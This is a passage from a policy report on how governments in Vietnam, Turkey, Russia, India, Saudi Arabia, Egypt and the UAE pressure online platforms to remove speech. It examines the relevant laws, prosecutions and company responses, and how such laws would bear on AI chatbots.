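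That argument is hard to dismiss, but even after the agreement, Vietnam asked for more restrictions in August and threatened to shut Facebook down if the company refused, according to The Star's *Vietnam threatens to shut down Facebook over censorship requests* (2020). In April, John Sifton of Human Rights Watch had predicted more demands and warned that other governments now knew how to get what they wanted from the company.

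Facebook confirmed the agreement in an emailed statement, and the effect showed up in its next transparency report. According to Amnesty International's *Viet Nam* (2020), restrictions under Vietnamese law rose from 77 in one reporting period to 834 in the next. Outsiders could use these figures to measure the change, but not to judge whether any particular post should have stayed up. Human Rights Watch asked Facebook to explain how it reached its decision, publish any human rights assessment it had made, and say how it would make amends to the people it had censored.

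### Two elections

Geo-blocking preserves a post for readers abroad, which is worth least when the post is meant for voters at home.

Two days before Turkey's presidential and parliamentary elections on 14 May 2023, Twitter announced that it was limiting access to some content in Turkey to keep the service available there. Turkey had already restricted access to Twitter that February, after the earthquakes. Twitter later said it had acted on four accounts and 409 posts named in court orders, after what it took to be a final threat to slow the service down. It said it had objected to the orders in court but could take no further legal step before voting began. Elon Musk, its owner, described the choice as having all of Twitter throttled or limiting access to some posts.

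Twitter disclosed a good deal, including the number of posts and the threat. But Turkish voters lost access to the posts when they mattered most, and even a successful objection could not have restored them in time.

Allies of the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny made an app that recommended, for each district, the candidate most likely to beat the ruling party. On 17 September 2021, the first of three days of parliamentary voting, Apple and Google removed it from their Russian app stores. A person familiar with Google's decision told The New York Times that Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the company's local staff and had named individuals. Yahoo's lawyer had cited the same kind of risk to employees as a reason for obeying Chinese demands. This risk deserves more weight than lost revenue, because the employees who would go to prison usually have no say in the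 policy.

Apple told the app's makers that the app contained content that was illegal in Russia. Neither company gave the public a full explanation at the time. The app remained available in other countries, but hardly anyone there had a use for it.

### X and India's Sahyog portal

India relies on a large volume of removal notices, which officials send to internet companies through a government portal called Sahyog when they consider content unlawful. The notices are based on section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, under which a company can lose its legal protection for users' posts if it leaves unlawful material up after being notified. X argues that this section doesn't give officials the power to issue their own blocking orders, and that they must use section 69A of the same act, which has procedural safeguards. The dispute is about the first condition of the three-part test,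 that a restriction be set out in law.

The Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge in September 2025. The judge held that social media could not be left "in a state of anarchic freedom", according to Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground*. X appealed. It said the ruling would let "millions of police officers" demand removals without a judge reviewing them, according to Storyboard18.

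X disclosed in its appeal that it had received 29,118 removal requests from Indian authorities between January and June 2025 and had complied with 26,641 of them, according to BOOM's *X Corp Appeals Karnataka HC Again, Cites 91% Compliance Rate*. X cited the figures to show that it obeyed the law. But a company's public resistance may change little for its users, since X granted nine in ten requests while contesting the system in court. Some of those requests were surely justified, and the totals do not separate fraudsters' posts from journalists'. Singh's *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* describes takedowns on X and Meta's platforms that left journalists, activists and political parties with little explanation or legal recourse.

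On 22 July 2026 India's Supreme Court put the appeal and three related cases on hold while it considered a government request asking it to take them over, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. X has remained under pressure to join the portal, and in August it asked another court to modify an order to do so, as reported in LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In October the Supreme Court described Sahyog as a possible tool for detecting and removing child abuse material and said it expected much more of the portal than it could yet do, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). Those remarks suggest that the judges see a use for the portal, but they did not decide X's challenge.

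### What Meta changed after Öcalan's Isolation

A government can also avoid geo-blocking by reporting a post as a breach of the company's own rules. If the company agrees, it deletes the post worldwide and does not count the removal as one made under national law. The Oversight Board addressed this issue in a 2021 case called Öcalan's Isolation. Instagram had removed a post about the prison conditions of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Meta, then called Facebook, had lost track of an internal exception that allowed such discussion, and it restored the post. Unless the company explains such a removal, the user cannot tell whether it resulted from a company mistake or a government demand.

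The Oversight Board recommended that Meta tell users when it removes their content because of a government request, and whether the request alleged a breach of local law or of Meta's own rules. It also asked Meta to publish how many requests of each kind it receives. According to the Board, Meta began giving the notices in 2024 and published evidence that they were reaching users. Progress on the second recommendation is less clear, because the Board says only that Meta maintains a page with "some information" on such requests.

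Chatbot companies could create the same gap. The Oversight Board points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several others tell their users not to violate local laws. As with MSN's terms of use, a provider could rely on that rule and never record that a government was involved.

### Why a chatbot's answer is harder to block

In all these cases the state could point to something that already existed, such as an auction listing, an account, an app or a numbered list of 409 posts. Netflix could likewise withdraw a single episode in Saudi Arabia. Because each item is fixed, the company can block it without blocking anything else. A court can read it and decide whether it is unlawful, and its author can defend it.

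If a Saudi court objects to a flyer accusing the crown prince of wasting public money, a social network can hide that flyer from users in Saudi Arabia. A chatbot provider would achieve almost nothing by blocking one flyer, because the model will write a differently worded one for the next person who asks. To comply, the provider has to turn the court's objection into a general rule and apply it to answers the model has not yet written.

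A chatbot rule could forbid the accusation itself, but it would then have to cover paraphrases, translations and jokes, and the provider would have to decide whether users may still ask if the accusation is true. The rule could instead forbid the topic, which is easier to enforce but would also block questions about the published budget. Or it could forbid the viewpoint and let the model discuss royal spending only in approving terms, which would mislead users most because the answers would look complete.

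The French experts faced an early form of this problem. One of their options was for Yahoo's search engine to ignore all French users' requests containing the word "Nazi". This simple filter would also have stopped a French historian from searching for books about the Nazi period. Twitter avoided the problem in 2012 by acting only after it received a request about specific content. Its users were sending a billion posts every four days, and it called filtering them in advance "neither desirable nor realistic". A chatbot provider that wants to obey a speech law has little choice but to filter in advance.

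Such a rule is harder to justify under the three-part test than removing one post, because the state cannot show that a statement poses a particular threat before it exists. The provider's engineers also end up deciding where the law's limits lie.

Chatbot providers would also find it harder to notify people about blocked content and to measure how much they block. Besseres Hannover could contest its block because Twitter told the group about it. A missing chatbot answer has no outside author to notify, and the user who asked for it does not know what it would have contained. Counts of government demands in a transparency report would also be less informative, since a single demand could change millions of answers. A provider would have to publish the rule, or at least describe which subjects and views it restricts and where.

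The difference has exceptions. When Grok replies publicly on X, its reply becomes an ordinary post that a government can order blocked, as Turkey did in 2025. A court could also order a narrow restriction, such as a ban on naming a protected witness, which a provider could apply without restricting much else. Laws against insulting a ruler or spreading rumours are much vaguer, so a provider would have to decide for itself what they forbid.

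## Saudi Arabia: the Anti-Cyber Crime Law and the removed Netflix episode

Saudi Arabia prosecutes online speech under two broad laws, the Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 and a counter-terrorism law of 2017. In 2018 the telecoms regulator used the Anti-Cyber Crime Law to get Netflix to remove one episode of a comedy show. By 2026 prosecutors were using the same law to make social networks block whole accounts.

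### What Article 6 forbids

Article 6 of the Anti-Cyber Crime Law makes it a crime to produce, prepare, send or store material "impinging on public order, religious values, public morals, and privacy" by computer or over a network. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of three million riyals (about $800,000), or both. These details come from the official English translation published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The article also covers websites for human trafficking, pornography, gambling and drugs.

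The law opens with ten definitions, including "computer" and "web site", but it does not define public order, religious values or public morals. Officials have since supplied meanings. Saudi Gazette's *5-year jail, 3 million fine for rumormongers* (2018) reports that in October 2018 the Public Prosecution said Article 6 covered rumours and fake news that might affect public order. The Public Prosecution also announced that online satire could be a cybercrime if it disrupted public order, according to The Express Tribune's *Saudi Arabia declares online satire punishable offence*. Article 6 mentions neither rumours nor satire. Officials can therefore use it as a false-news law even though it does not mention falsehood, and a true statement could break it just as easily.

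A person can commit the offence just by preparing or storing the material, without publishing it. The law predates chatbots, but on its wording, a user in Riyadh who asks a chatbot for a flyer against the crown prince and saves it may have prepared and stored illegal material, and the chatbot's provider may have produced it. Companies count as persons under the law, and anyone who assists a crime faces up to the full penalty if the crime takes place and up to half if it does not. The state may also shut down a service, even permanently, if the service was the source of a crime and its owner knew about it.

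### Heavier sentences under the counter-terrorism law

Under Article 30 of the *Law on Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2017), which the Saudi central bank (SAMA) publishes in English, anyone who calls the king or crown prince an infidel, or "challenges him in his religion or justice", even implicitly, faces five to ten years in prison. The minimum sentence equals the maximum prison term under Article 6 of the Anti-Cyber Crime Law. A flyer accusing the crown prince of jailing people unjustly would seem to fit the wording.

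Article 34 sets a sentence of three to eight years in prison for supporting a terrorist ideology or expressing sympathy with it. The law's definition of terrorism does not require violence, and it includes acts intended to disturb public order or "undermine state reputation or status". Human Rights Watch (2017) objected that the law criminalised many peaceful acts with no connection to terrorism.

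Prosecutors can also detain suspects for up to a year before they need a court to extend the detention, can bar contact with them for 90 days, and can restrict their access to a lawyer.

Prosecutors and the State Security Presidency can order any person to hand over records, and the recipient may tell almost nobody that the order exists. A chatbot provider that obeyed could not warn a user that the state had asked for their conversations, though it would have less to hand over if it kept few of them. The secrecy rule covers demands for records, so it would not by itself stop a provider from telling users that it had withheld an answer.

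### Salma al-Shehab and Mohammed al-Ghamdi

Salma al-Shehab was a Saudi doctoral student at the University of Leeds with about 2,600 followers on X. Saudi authorities detained her in 2021 over tweets that, according to a rights group quoted by L'Orient Today, called for reforms and the release of prisoners of conscience. In 2022 a court sentenced her to six years in prison on charges of spreading false information and helping people who wanted to "disturb public order". On appeal, judges raised the sentence to 34 years. Later rulings cut it to 27 years and then, in September 2024, to four years with another four suspended.

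Salma al-Shehab left prison on 10 February 2025, about two months after her prison term had expired, according to *Salma al-Shehab released from prison, but must now be granted full freedom* (2025) by ALQST, a Saudi human rights group that works from exile. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, reports that her release is conditional for four years and that an eight-year travel ban will prevent her from finishing her doctorate in Britain.

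A Saudi court convicted Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, on terrorism charges and sentenced him to death in July 2023 for posts on X and YouTube. He had criticised the king, the crown prince and Saudi foreign policy, and had called for the release of detained clerics, according to Amnesty International's *Death Sentence for Social Media Posts Commuted*. Two months later Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Fox News that the government was "ashamed" of the case and hoped the outcome could change, according to NDTV. An appeals court overturned the death sentence in August 2024 and the next month sentenced al-Ghamdi to 30 years on the same charges. Thirty years is three times the maximum under Article 30, so the judges presumably combined several offences or relied on more serious ones.

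The statutes gave little basis for predicting these prison sentences. Al-Shehab's went from six years to 34 and then down to four, all for the same tweets. A chatbot could truthfully warn a user in Riyadh that the legal risk was serious, but it could not usefully estimate the penalty. Models in the Oversight Board's test often cited legal and safety risks when they advised against protesting in restrictive countries, and that concern has a real basis in Saudi Arabia.

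Amnesty International UK's *Tourists and pilgrims from around the world jailed for social media posts* warns that visitors to Saudi Arabia risk prison for posts they published before they arrived. Police arrested Ahmed al-Doush, a British business analyst, at Riyadh airport in August 2024 as he was leaving after a family visit. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison over his social media use, and appeals reduced the sentence to eight years and then, in April 2026, to five, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *Saudi Arabia Cracks Down on Online Critics* (2026).

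The authorities police more than attacks on the royal family. In May 2026 Saudis began posting the résumés of foreigners in senior jobs at state-owned companies and complaining that some were underqualified. CIVICUS Monitor also reports that the media regulator questioned 49 citizens over 68 alleged violations. The regulator cited public order and national security but did not say how the posts threatened either.

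### Netflix and *Patriot Act*

On 28 October 2018, shortly after the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, Netflix released the second episode of *Patriot Act*, a satirical news show presented by the American comedian Hasan Minhaj. Minhaj mocked the idea that bin Salman was a reformer and, according to BusinessDay, urged technology companies to stop taking Saudi investment.

In December the Saudi telecoms regulator, then called the Communications and Information Technology Commission, sent Netflix a legal notice. The regulator claimed that the episode violated the first paragraph of Article 6, according to an Associated Press report that PEN America carried under the title *Netflix criticized for yanking comedian's episode in Saudi Arabia*. Netflix withdrew the episode in Saudi Arabia, and the Financial Times made the removal public on 1 January 2019. Fortune (2019) quoted the company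 as saying it had acted only after "a valid legal request" and to comply with local law.

Netflix met two standards that Microsoft had adopted for its own blogs in 2006: it waited for a formal notice, and it blocked the episode only in Saudi Arabia. The rest of the series remained available there. But Netflix was describing the paperwork when it called the request valid. Its statement did not address whether a comedian's criticism of a ruler could justify a restriction, which a company should ask under Principle 23.

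Saudis could still watch the episode on YouTube. Minhaj joked that a good way to stop people from watching a show was to ban it, make it trend and then leave it on YouTube. The block seems to have done more to protect Netflix from the regulator than to keep Saudis from seeing the episode.

Critics disagreed about how much to blame the company. Amnesty International UK said that Netflix was "in danger of facilitating" the kingdom's intolerance of free expression. PEN America mostly criticized the Saudi state and said the case showed how hard restrictive local laws are for global platforms. A Freedom House commentary welcomed how narrow the removal was but argued that Netflix did not seem to have exhausted its legal options, which could include objecting to the regulator and appealing to the courts. An appeal would probably have failed, given how Saudi courts treated al-Shehab and al-Ghamdi,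 but it might have forced the regulator to explain what was unlawful about the episode.

Reed Hastings, Netflix's chief executive, gave a different defence in November 2019. "We're not in the news business," he said, adding that the company was trying to entertain rather than speak truth to power, according to TheWrap's *Netflix CEO on Censoring 'Patriot Act With Hasan Minhaj' in Saudi Arabia*. This fairly describes most of what Netflix sells, but it is an odd description of a show about current affairs. A general-purpose chatbot could not use the same defence, because people routinely ask chatbots about the news.

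Netflix had also removed only nine items worldwide in response to written government demands in the 23 years between its founding and February 2020, when it first published a count, according to Axios' *Netflix reveals its 9 government takedown requests* (2020). That is few enough for a company to have a lawyer examine each request closely.

### From one episode to whole accounts

The demands grew much broader in 2026. In August the same regulator, now renamed, sent Meta a prosecutor's order against 183 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages, again under Article 6. The content included satire, political speech and reporting on regional conflicts, some of it by media and civil society organisations. Meta's *Content Restrictions Case studies* lists criminal liability and fines as the main risks of refusing, and blocking as a lesser risk. Meta removed 92 of the items for breaking its own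 rules, blocked the other 91 in Saudi Arabia and notified the affected users.

None of the 183 stayed available to Saudi users. But a threat of penalties and blocking does not always lead to full compliance. Meta reported that risk in Vietnam too, yet that month it restricted only 23 of the 100 pages and profiles on one list.

X had already blocked at least 65 accounts in the kingdom, starting on 13 July 2026, after first taking no action on a Saudi notification in late May, according to ALQST's *X joins list of platforms geo-blocking human rights accounts* (2026). One belonged to Abdullah Alaoudh, a Saudi researcher who had written about the Netflix case in *Saudi Censorship Tactics Meet Netflix* (Alaoudh, 2019). X emailed the account holders and attached the prosecutors' ruling, which identified no unlawful posts and provided no way to appeal. Account holders on TikTok and Snapchat got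 no notice, according to *Saudi authorities block opposition accounts on TikTok, Snapchat, and Meta*, a report by SANAD, another Saudi rights group.

Netflix knew which episode the regulator objected to, but nobody had told the people blocked on X which post was illegal, so they could not have complied by deleting it. If prosecutors made a similar demand of a chatbot provider, they might ask it to stop using certain people or organisations as sources in web searches. Users would still get fluent answers about Saudi prisons, but those answers would lack information from the groups that document them.

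### What is known about Humain Chat

Saudi Arabia also has its own chatbot, Humain Chat, which belongs to Humain, an AI company formed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The chatbot launched in 2025, at first only inside the country, and can search the web in real time, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. It runs on ALLaM, a family of Arabic and English models begun by the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency.

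The developers built some versions of ALLaM on Meta's Llama 2 and trained others from scratch. More than 160 government organisations helped to compile the training data, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of national AI models. Data gathered with that much official help may well favour official accounts of Saudi politics, but this is a guess, and the survey does not measure any such effect.

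News coverage of the launch also relied on inference. Gizmodo's *Saudi AI Firm Launches Halal Chatbot* cites Bloomberg's suggestion that the chatbot might comply with government censorship requests, and calls this "unquestionably true". Gizmodo's evidence is the kingdom's record of restricting the internet, including a score of 25 out of 100 from Freedom House. The article does not report asking the chatbot a political question. The kingdom's record is still a good reason to suspect censorship, and Humain is less able than Netflix to resist an order because the state owns it.

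In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, Nacar (2025), a researcher in Riyadh, tested the chatbot by entering 23 prompts five times each through the public interface. Three other language models scored the 115 responses. The prompts covered dialects, reasoning, factual knowledge, writing and safety, but had no category for political criticism. The safety prompts included attempts to override the model's instructions and a trick question about the first person to live in the future.

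The safety score of 4.54 out of 5 is not evidence of political openness, because Nacar's judges rated safety as avoiding "harmful or prohibited content". A refusal to criticise the crown prince could therefore have earned a high mark. The closest Nacar came to politics was a question, in the dialect of western Saudi Arabia, about the day's news in Jeddah. The chatbot produced long bulletins on the weather, local achievements, security events and property projects. Nacar judged them accurate, but accurate bulletins can still omit political news such as an arrest.

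A better test would be to ask Humain Chat about events with a documented outcome, such as al-Ghamdi's sentence, along with matching questions about other countries. Researchers could run the same questions on a smaller ALLaM model that anyone can download, described in SDAIA's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*. If the downloadable model answered questions that Humain Chat refused, that would suggest a restriction in the product, but it would not prove one, because the two use different versions of ALLaM.

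### The government's reasons and the three-part test

The stated purposes of the Anti-Cyber Crime Law are to protect information security, the legitimate use of computers, the national economy, and "public interest, morals, and common values". The Public Prosecution repeated several of these purposes in 2022, according to Saudi Gazette's *Anti-Cyber Crime Law aims to protect the national economy* (2022). The media regulator goes further and regards "irresponsible freedom of expression" on social media as criminal by nature and a threat to the community's security, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

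Some of these aims are legitimate under the three-part test. Its closed list includes public order and public morals, and protecting privacy serves the rights of others. The list does not include religious values or the economy. The counter-terrorism law protects the state's reputation, which is hard to fit under a ground meant for the reputations of other people.

Article 6 does worse on legality. The government published it, and its maximum penalties are clear, but people cannot adjust their conduct to a ban on impinging on public order when officials may later apply it to satire or complaints about hiring. ALQST's *New Saudi terrorism law* (2017) makes the same criticism of the counter-terrorism law, calling its terms "general, over-broad and imprecise".

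Saudi enforcement is hardest to justify on necessity and proportionality. The state would have to show a direct connection between al-Shehab's tweets and a threat serious enough to justify even the original six-year sentence, and nothing in the reported charges establishes one. An order that blocks an entire account without naming a post cannot be the least intrusive way to deal with an unlawful post.

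Some requests under Article 6 can still be legitimate despite these failures. A provider could properly refuse, in Sydney as well as Riyadh, to help a user publish someone's medical records, which the privacy clause would also forbid. But the flyer criticising the crown prince falls under the same article and carries the same maximum penalty, so a provider that sorted requests only by the law cited would treat the flyer and the medical records alike.

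## Egypt: false-news laws and the duties of online services

Egypt's Penal Code explicitly forbids false news, whereas Saudi prosecutors had to announce that Article 6 covered rumours. Two Egyptian laws from 2018, Law 175 on information technology crimes and Law 180 on the press and media, extend the state's powers online. A single Facebook post can break all three laws. Unlike Saudi Arabia, Egypt is bound by the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so a law that fails the three-part test also breaches Egypt's treaty duties.

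### False news in the Penal Code

The code has three main articles on false news, which Abdel Zaher (2026) quotes in *Providing Access to Information Instead of Pursuing Rumors*, a paper for the Egyptian free-expression group AFTE.

| Article | Conduct | Prison term | Fine (Egyptian pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80(d) | An Egyptian deliberately spreads false news abroad about conditions in Egypt, in a way that could harm the state's financial standing, prestige or reputation | Six months to five years | 100 to 500 |
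| 102 bis | Anyone deliberately spreads false news that could disturb public order, cause panic or harm the public interest | Length not stated | 50 to 200 |
| 188 | Anyone publishes false news in bad faith that is likely to have similar effects | Up to one year | 5,000 to 20,000 |

These articles mainly put the person who makes the statement at legal risk. Prosecutors must show that the person made it public with criminal intent, so on paper the offences are narrower than the one in Saudi Arabia's Article 6. But the code does not define false news, and Abdel Zaher points out that judges have wide freedom to decide what harms the state's "prestige".

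### Law 175: accounts, blocking and stored data

Egypt's *Law No. 175 of 2018 Concerning Information Technology Crimes* (2018) contains no false-news offence, but Article 27 punishes anyone who creates, manages or uses a website or account to commit or facilitate any crime. The penalty is at least two years in prison, a fine of 100,000 to 300,000 pounds (about $1,800 to $5,300), or both. Publishing false news in bad faith carries at most a year in prison under Article 188 of the Penal Code, but using an account to do it carries at least two years under Article 27, unless the judge imposes only a fine.

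Article 25 punishes anyone who violates "any of the family principles or values in Egyptian society" with at least six months in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 pounds, or both. The law does not define these values. In July 2020 a Cairo court convicted Haneen Hossam and Mawada al-Adham, two young women with large TikTok followings, of this offence and sentenced each to two years in prison and a fine of 300,000 pounds. That fine is three times the maximum in Article 25 but equal to the maximum in Article 27, so the court seems to have punished them for running the accounts as well. An appeals court overturned the prison terms in January 2021, but prosecutors then charged both women with human trafficking.

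Under Article 7, the state can block a website in Egypt or abroad as follows:

1. Investigators need evidence that the site is publishing something that is an offence under Law 175 and that threatens national security, the country's safety or its economy.
2. The investigating authority orders the block and sends the order to a court within 24 hours.
3. The court has 72 hours to accept or reject the order, with reasons.
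4. In urgent cases, enforcement agencies can go straight to the telecoms regulator, which tells service providers to block the content immediately. The agency then has 48 hours to report to the investigating authority, and the court procedure follows.

In an urgent case, a site could be unavailable for six days before a judge rules. Still, its owner gets a court decision and a right of appeal, unlike the people whose X accounts Saudi prosecutors had blocked. The law's definition of national security removes much of this protection, because it includes "issues related to the Presidency", the army, the police and the intelligence service. An article about the president's spending could fall under it. Egypt was already blocking sites before it had this procedure. According to RSF's *NGOs ask Egypt to repeal or amend new laws*, the authorities had blocked more than 500 since spring 2017, and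 Law 175 legalised the practice.

A service provider that disobeys a court's blocking order risks a fine of up to a million Egyptian pounds, and the person responsible risks at least a year in prison. If the refusal harms national security, the fine can reach 20 million pounds (about $360,000).

Providers must also keep certain data for 180 days, including the user's identity, records of communications traffic and devices, and data related to the system's content where the provider controls it. Failing to do so carries a fine of five to ten million pounds. Investigators can demand the data with a reasoned order, and providers must give national security agencies the "technical capabilities" they need on request. A chatbot provider may want to tell Egyptian users about withheld answers without recording who asked, but the law might require that record.

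### Law 180: large accounts as media outlets

Law 180 bans false news in newspapers, on websites and blogs, and on personal accounts with more than 5,000 followers. The Supreme Council for Media Regulation can suspend or block an offending account by administrative decision, without a criminal conviction. The Penal Code still applies, so someone with a large account can lose it and go to prison for the same post. Media outlets must also store what they publish for at least a year and give the council access to it, according to TIMEP's *The Law Regulating the Press, Media, and the Supreme Council* (2018).

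Masaar's *Social Media Influencers* notes that neither the law nor its regulations explain why the threshold is 5,000 followers. A follower count is a poor guide to how many people will read a given post. Account holders also do not fully control how many followers they have, so someone whose post goes viral could become subject to media regulation within days.

### Three prosecutions

In December 2015 Hisham Genena, the head of Egypt's state audit agency, told a newspaper that corruption had cost the country 600 billion pounds. A committee appointed by President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi called the figure misleading, and Sisi dismissed him. In July 2016 a court sentenced Genena to a year in prison and a fine of 20,000 pounds for spreading false news, the maximum under Article 188. An appeals court suspended the prison term that December. An ordinary reader could not have checked Genena's figure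 or the committee's objection, because such an estimate depends on what counts as corruption and on accounts that are mostly open only to the state.

The activist Alaa Abdel Fattah shared a Facebook post about a prisoner who had allegedly died after torture. In December 2021 an emergency court, whose verdicts defendants cannot appeal, sentenced him to five years in prison for spreading false news. President Sisi pardoned him in September 2025. Here too the public could not check the claim, and the state both ran the prison and prosecuted him for sharing the post.

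Mona el-Mazbouh, a Lebanese tourist, posted a video in 2018 complaining of sexual harassment in Cairo and abusing the country at length. Prosecutors charged her with spreading false rumours that harmed Egypt's reputation and with insulting the Egyptian people, and a court sentenced her to eight years in prison. In September an appeals court replaced the sentence with a fine of 10,700 pounds and deportation, according to the Library of Congress (2018), which cites Article 80(d) as the applicable law. That article covers only Egyptians, according to the wording Abdel Zaher quotes. Much of what she said was also insult, which a court could hardly find false.

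The charge is common, though these cases drew unusual attention. Zawia3, an Egyptian news site, cites human rights reports that hundreds of detainees are accused of spreading false news or misusing social media, often together with terrorism charges.

### Free Basics and the reported demand for surveillance

In October 2015 Facebook and the mobile operator Etisalat launched Free Basics in Egypt, a service that let people use a small set of websites without paying for data. It stopped working on 30 December. Facebook said that more than three million Egyptians had used it, including a million who had never been online before.

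The following April, Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge of the dispute who said Egypt had blocked the service because Facebook would not let the government get around its security to spy on users. They did not specify what access officials had wanted. A spokesman for the communications ministry declined to discuss surveillance and said the regulator considered a free service harmful to competitors. An official had earlier said that Etisalat had only a two-month permit. These explanations could all be partly true, and no public document establishes why the service was blocked.

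If Reuters' sources were right, Facebook protected its users' privacy, but the users lost the service. Those who had no other way to get online lost the most. Facebook would have a weaker legal position today, because Law 175 requires providers to give security agencies technical help. Refusal is punishable by at least three months in prison and a fine of up to a million pounds. Egypt could still block a chatbot provider, though it would be harder to shut out than Free Basics, which depended on a local operator and its permit.

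### Higher fines and an unfinished AI law

In December 2025 the cabinet asked the Justice Ministry to draft higher fines for rumours and false news. According to Al Manassa's *Cabinet moves to raise ‘rumor’ fines as press union chief warns* (2025), the cabinet argued that existing penalties did not deter offenders and that tougher ones would protect public security and "the public image of the Egyptian state". *Egypt Moves to Raise Fines for False News, Reviews Digital Safety Measures* (Abbas, 2026) reports that the government was still preparing the amendments on 28 October 2026. That day the cabinet reviewed proposals for automated monitoring of social media and for an operations room whose responses would range from a warning to blocking, according to the news site Mansheet (2026).

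The government has a point that the fines are low, since the maximum in Article 80(d) is 500 pounds, or about $9. But the same article allows five years in prison, which is not a weak deterrent. The government also says that the problem is growing. The Cabinet Media Centre, which tracks and denies rumours, counted 113 per cent more of them in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Egyptian Streets' *Rumours in Egypt Nearly Double as Regional Turmoil Fuels Online Panic* (2026). This increase is difficult to assess. Abdel Zaher found that the centre's annual reports up to 2025 gave percentages without the number of rumours, the counting method or the criteria for calling something a rumour.

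Khaled Elbalshy, the head of the Journalists' Syndicate, replied to the cabinet that the remedy for false news is to correct it. He wants a law guaranteeing access to information, as the constitution requires, before he will reconsider the fines. Without one, he warned, the fines could become "a backdoor to imprisonment" and force newspapers to close. Abdel Zaher supports this argument with the example of another Egyptian law, which sets fines of up to five million pounds for publishing inaccurate weather information. No court appears to have used it, and Abdel Zaher credits the weather service's daily forecasts with keeping such rumours rare. The government has also promised an access law and was working to speed it up in July 2026, according to Nawar (2026) in *Egypt Moves to Pass Freedom of Information Law, Secure Sustainable Media Funding*.

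The critics have the better argument. Preventing panic is a legitimate aim under the three-part test, but protecting the state's prestige is not. The state could also have answered Genena by publishing the audits and Abdel Fattah by opening the prison to inspectors, which would have been less intrusive than prosecuting them.

Egypt has no AI law yet. CNTI's *Middle East and North Africa*, a review by a media research centre, said in June 2025 that the legislation was reportedly in its final stages. The newspaper Youm7 (2026) reported on 3 November 2026 that officials were working on the final wording. Until the law passes, existing laws, including Law 175, govern AI, according to Youm7. None of the 19 AI proposals CNTI reviewed from the region mentions freedom of expression.

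### Who publishes a chatbot's answer?

The answer given here is an analysis of the laws' wording, not an account of any ruling.

If a user in Cairo asks a chatbot about deaths in custody and the chatbot wrongly lists a living prisoner among the dead, probably nobody has committed a false-news offence when the answer appears. The Penal Code requires publicity, and only one person has seen the text. It also requires intent, and nobody at the company knew what the model would write. If the user posts the answer on Facebook, the user becomes the publisher. A user who believed the chatbot has still not deliberately spread a falsehood, though a court might not accept that defence.

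Article 102 bis also punishes people who possess documents containing false news that they intend to distribute or show to others. A user who asks for a leaflet containing false news and saves it to hand out could therefore break the law before anyone else reads it, while a user who asks the same question for private notes would not.

A prosecutor could argue that the provider is the publisher, because its service is open to everyone and may give thousands of people the same false statement. Law 175 would support this argument, because it defines a service provider as anyone who supplies information technology services to users and includes "content generation" in a website administrator's work. But Article 27 requires the purpose of committing or facilitating a crime, which the company behind a general-purpose chatbot does not have. The argument is stronger for public replies, such as those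 Grok posts on X. Grok's account has far more than 5,000 followers, so the Supreme Council could try to treat its operator as a media outlet under Law 180.

An official notice could supply the missing intent. If the Cabinet Media Centre denies a claim and a regulator sends the denial to the provider, the chatbot's continued repetition of the claim no longer looks like an innocent mistake. The provider would then face pressure to adopt the official version, even when it had good reason to doubt that version. The United Arab Emirates creates this pressure more directly by making it an offence to contradict official news.

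Staff abroad have some protection because, under Article 3, Law 175 applies to foreigners acting outside Egypt only if their conduct is also a crime where they did it. Harming the Egyptian state's prestige, for example, is not a crime in California. Employees in Cairo do not have this protection. They may also have to report users, since Article 35 punishes managers who learn that someone has committed a Law 175 offence through the company's systems and do not tell the authorities. The wording is not limited to hacking, though the drafters may have had that in mind. A provider that reads more of its users' conversations could therefore have to report more users.

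The state can block a chatbot without settling who wrote its output, because Article 7 concerns what a site publishes. A provider might therefore refuse every sensitive question about Egypt to stay available. That would go well beyond what the false-news offences seem to require, since they leave room for private answers. A warning when users ask for something to post or hand out would fit the law more closely, and would come when their own legal risk begins.

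## The United Arab Emirates: the rumours law and a national version of ChatGPT

In the United Arab Emirates, contradicting an official announcement can be a crime in itself, whereas under Egyptian law an official denial can help prosecutors show that a person who repeats a claim knows it is false. The UAE rule is in *Federal Decree-Law No. (34) of 2021 On Countering Rumors and Cybercrimes*, which took effect on 2 January 2022. The government's website lists combating rumours and fake news among the law's aims, along with preventing fraud and protecting government databases.

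In early 2026 Iran began attacking the United Arab Emirates with missiles and drones, and the Emirati authorities arrested hundreds of people over what they had filmed or posted. A few weeks before the attacks began, the news site Semafor had reported that OpenAI was preparing a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government.

### Contradicting an official announcement

Article 52 applies to anyone who uses the internet or a digital device to publish, share or reshare any of the following:

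- false news or data
- "false, tendentious, misleading or erroneous rumors or reports"
- rumours or reports "contrary to what has been announced officially"
- provocative advertisements that would stir up public opinion, spread terror, or harm public order, public health, the economy or the public interest

In the official English translation, the harms in the last item seem to apply only to the advertisements. If so, a prosecutor would not have to prove that a report contradicting an official announcement was false or harmful. If officials announced that a warehouse fire was out, a resident who then posted a genuine video of the flames could be breaking the law.

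Article 52 also covers "erroneous" reports and does not mention intent, whereas Egypt's Penal Code requires the speaker to act deliberately or in bad faith. General rules of Emirati criminal law may add a similar requirement.

This rule would be hard for a chatbot to follow, because whether an answer is legal depends on what officials have announced by the time it appears. A model whose training ended in the spring can easily contradict an announcement made in the autumn. The provider could have the model check government news before every answer, but would still have to decide what the model should do when that news is wrong.

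### The prison terms are minimums

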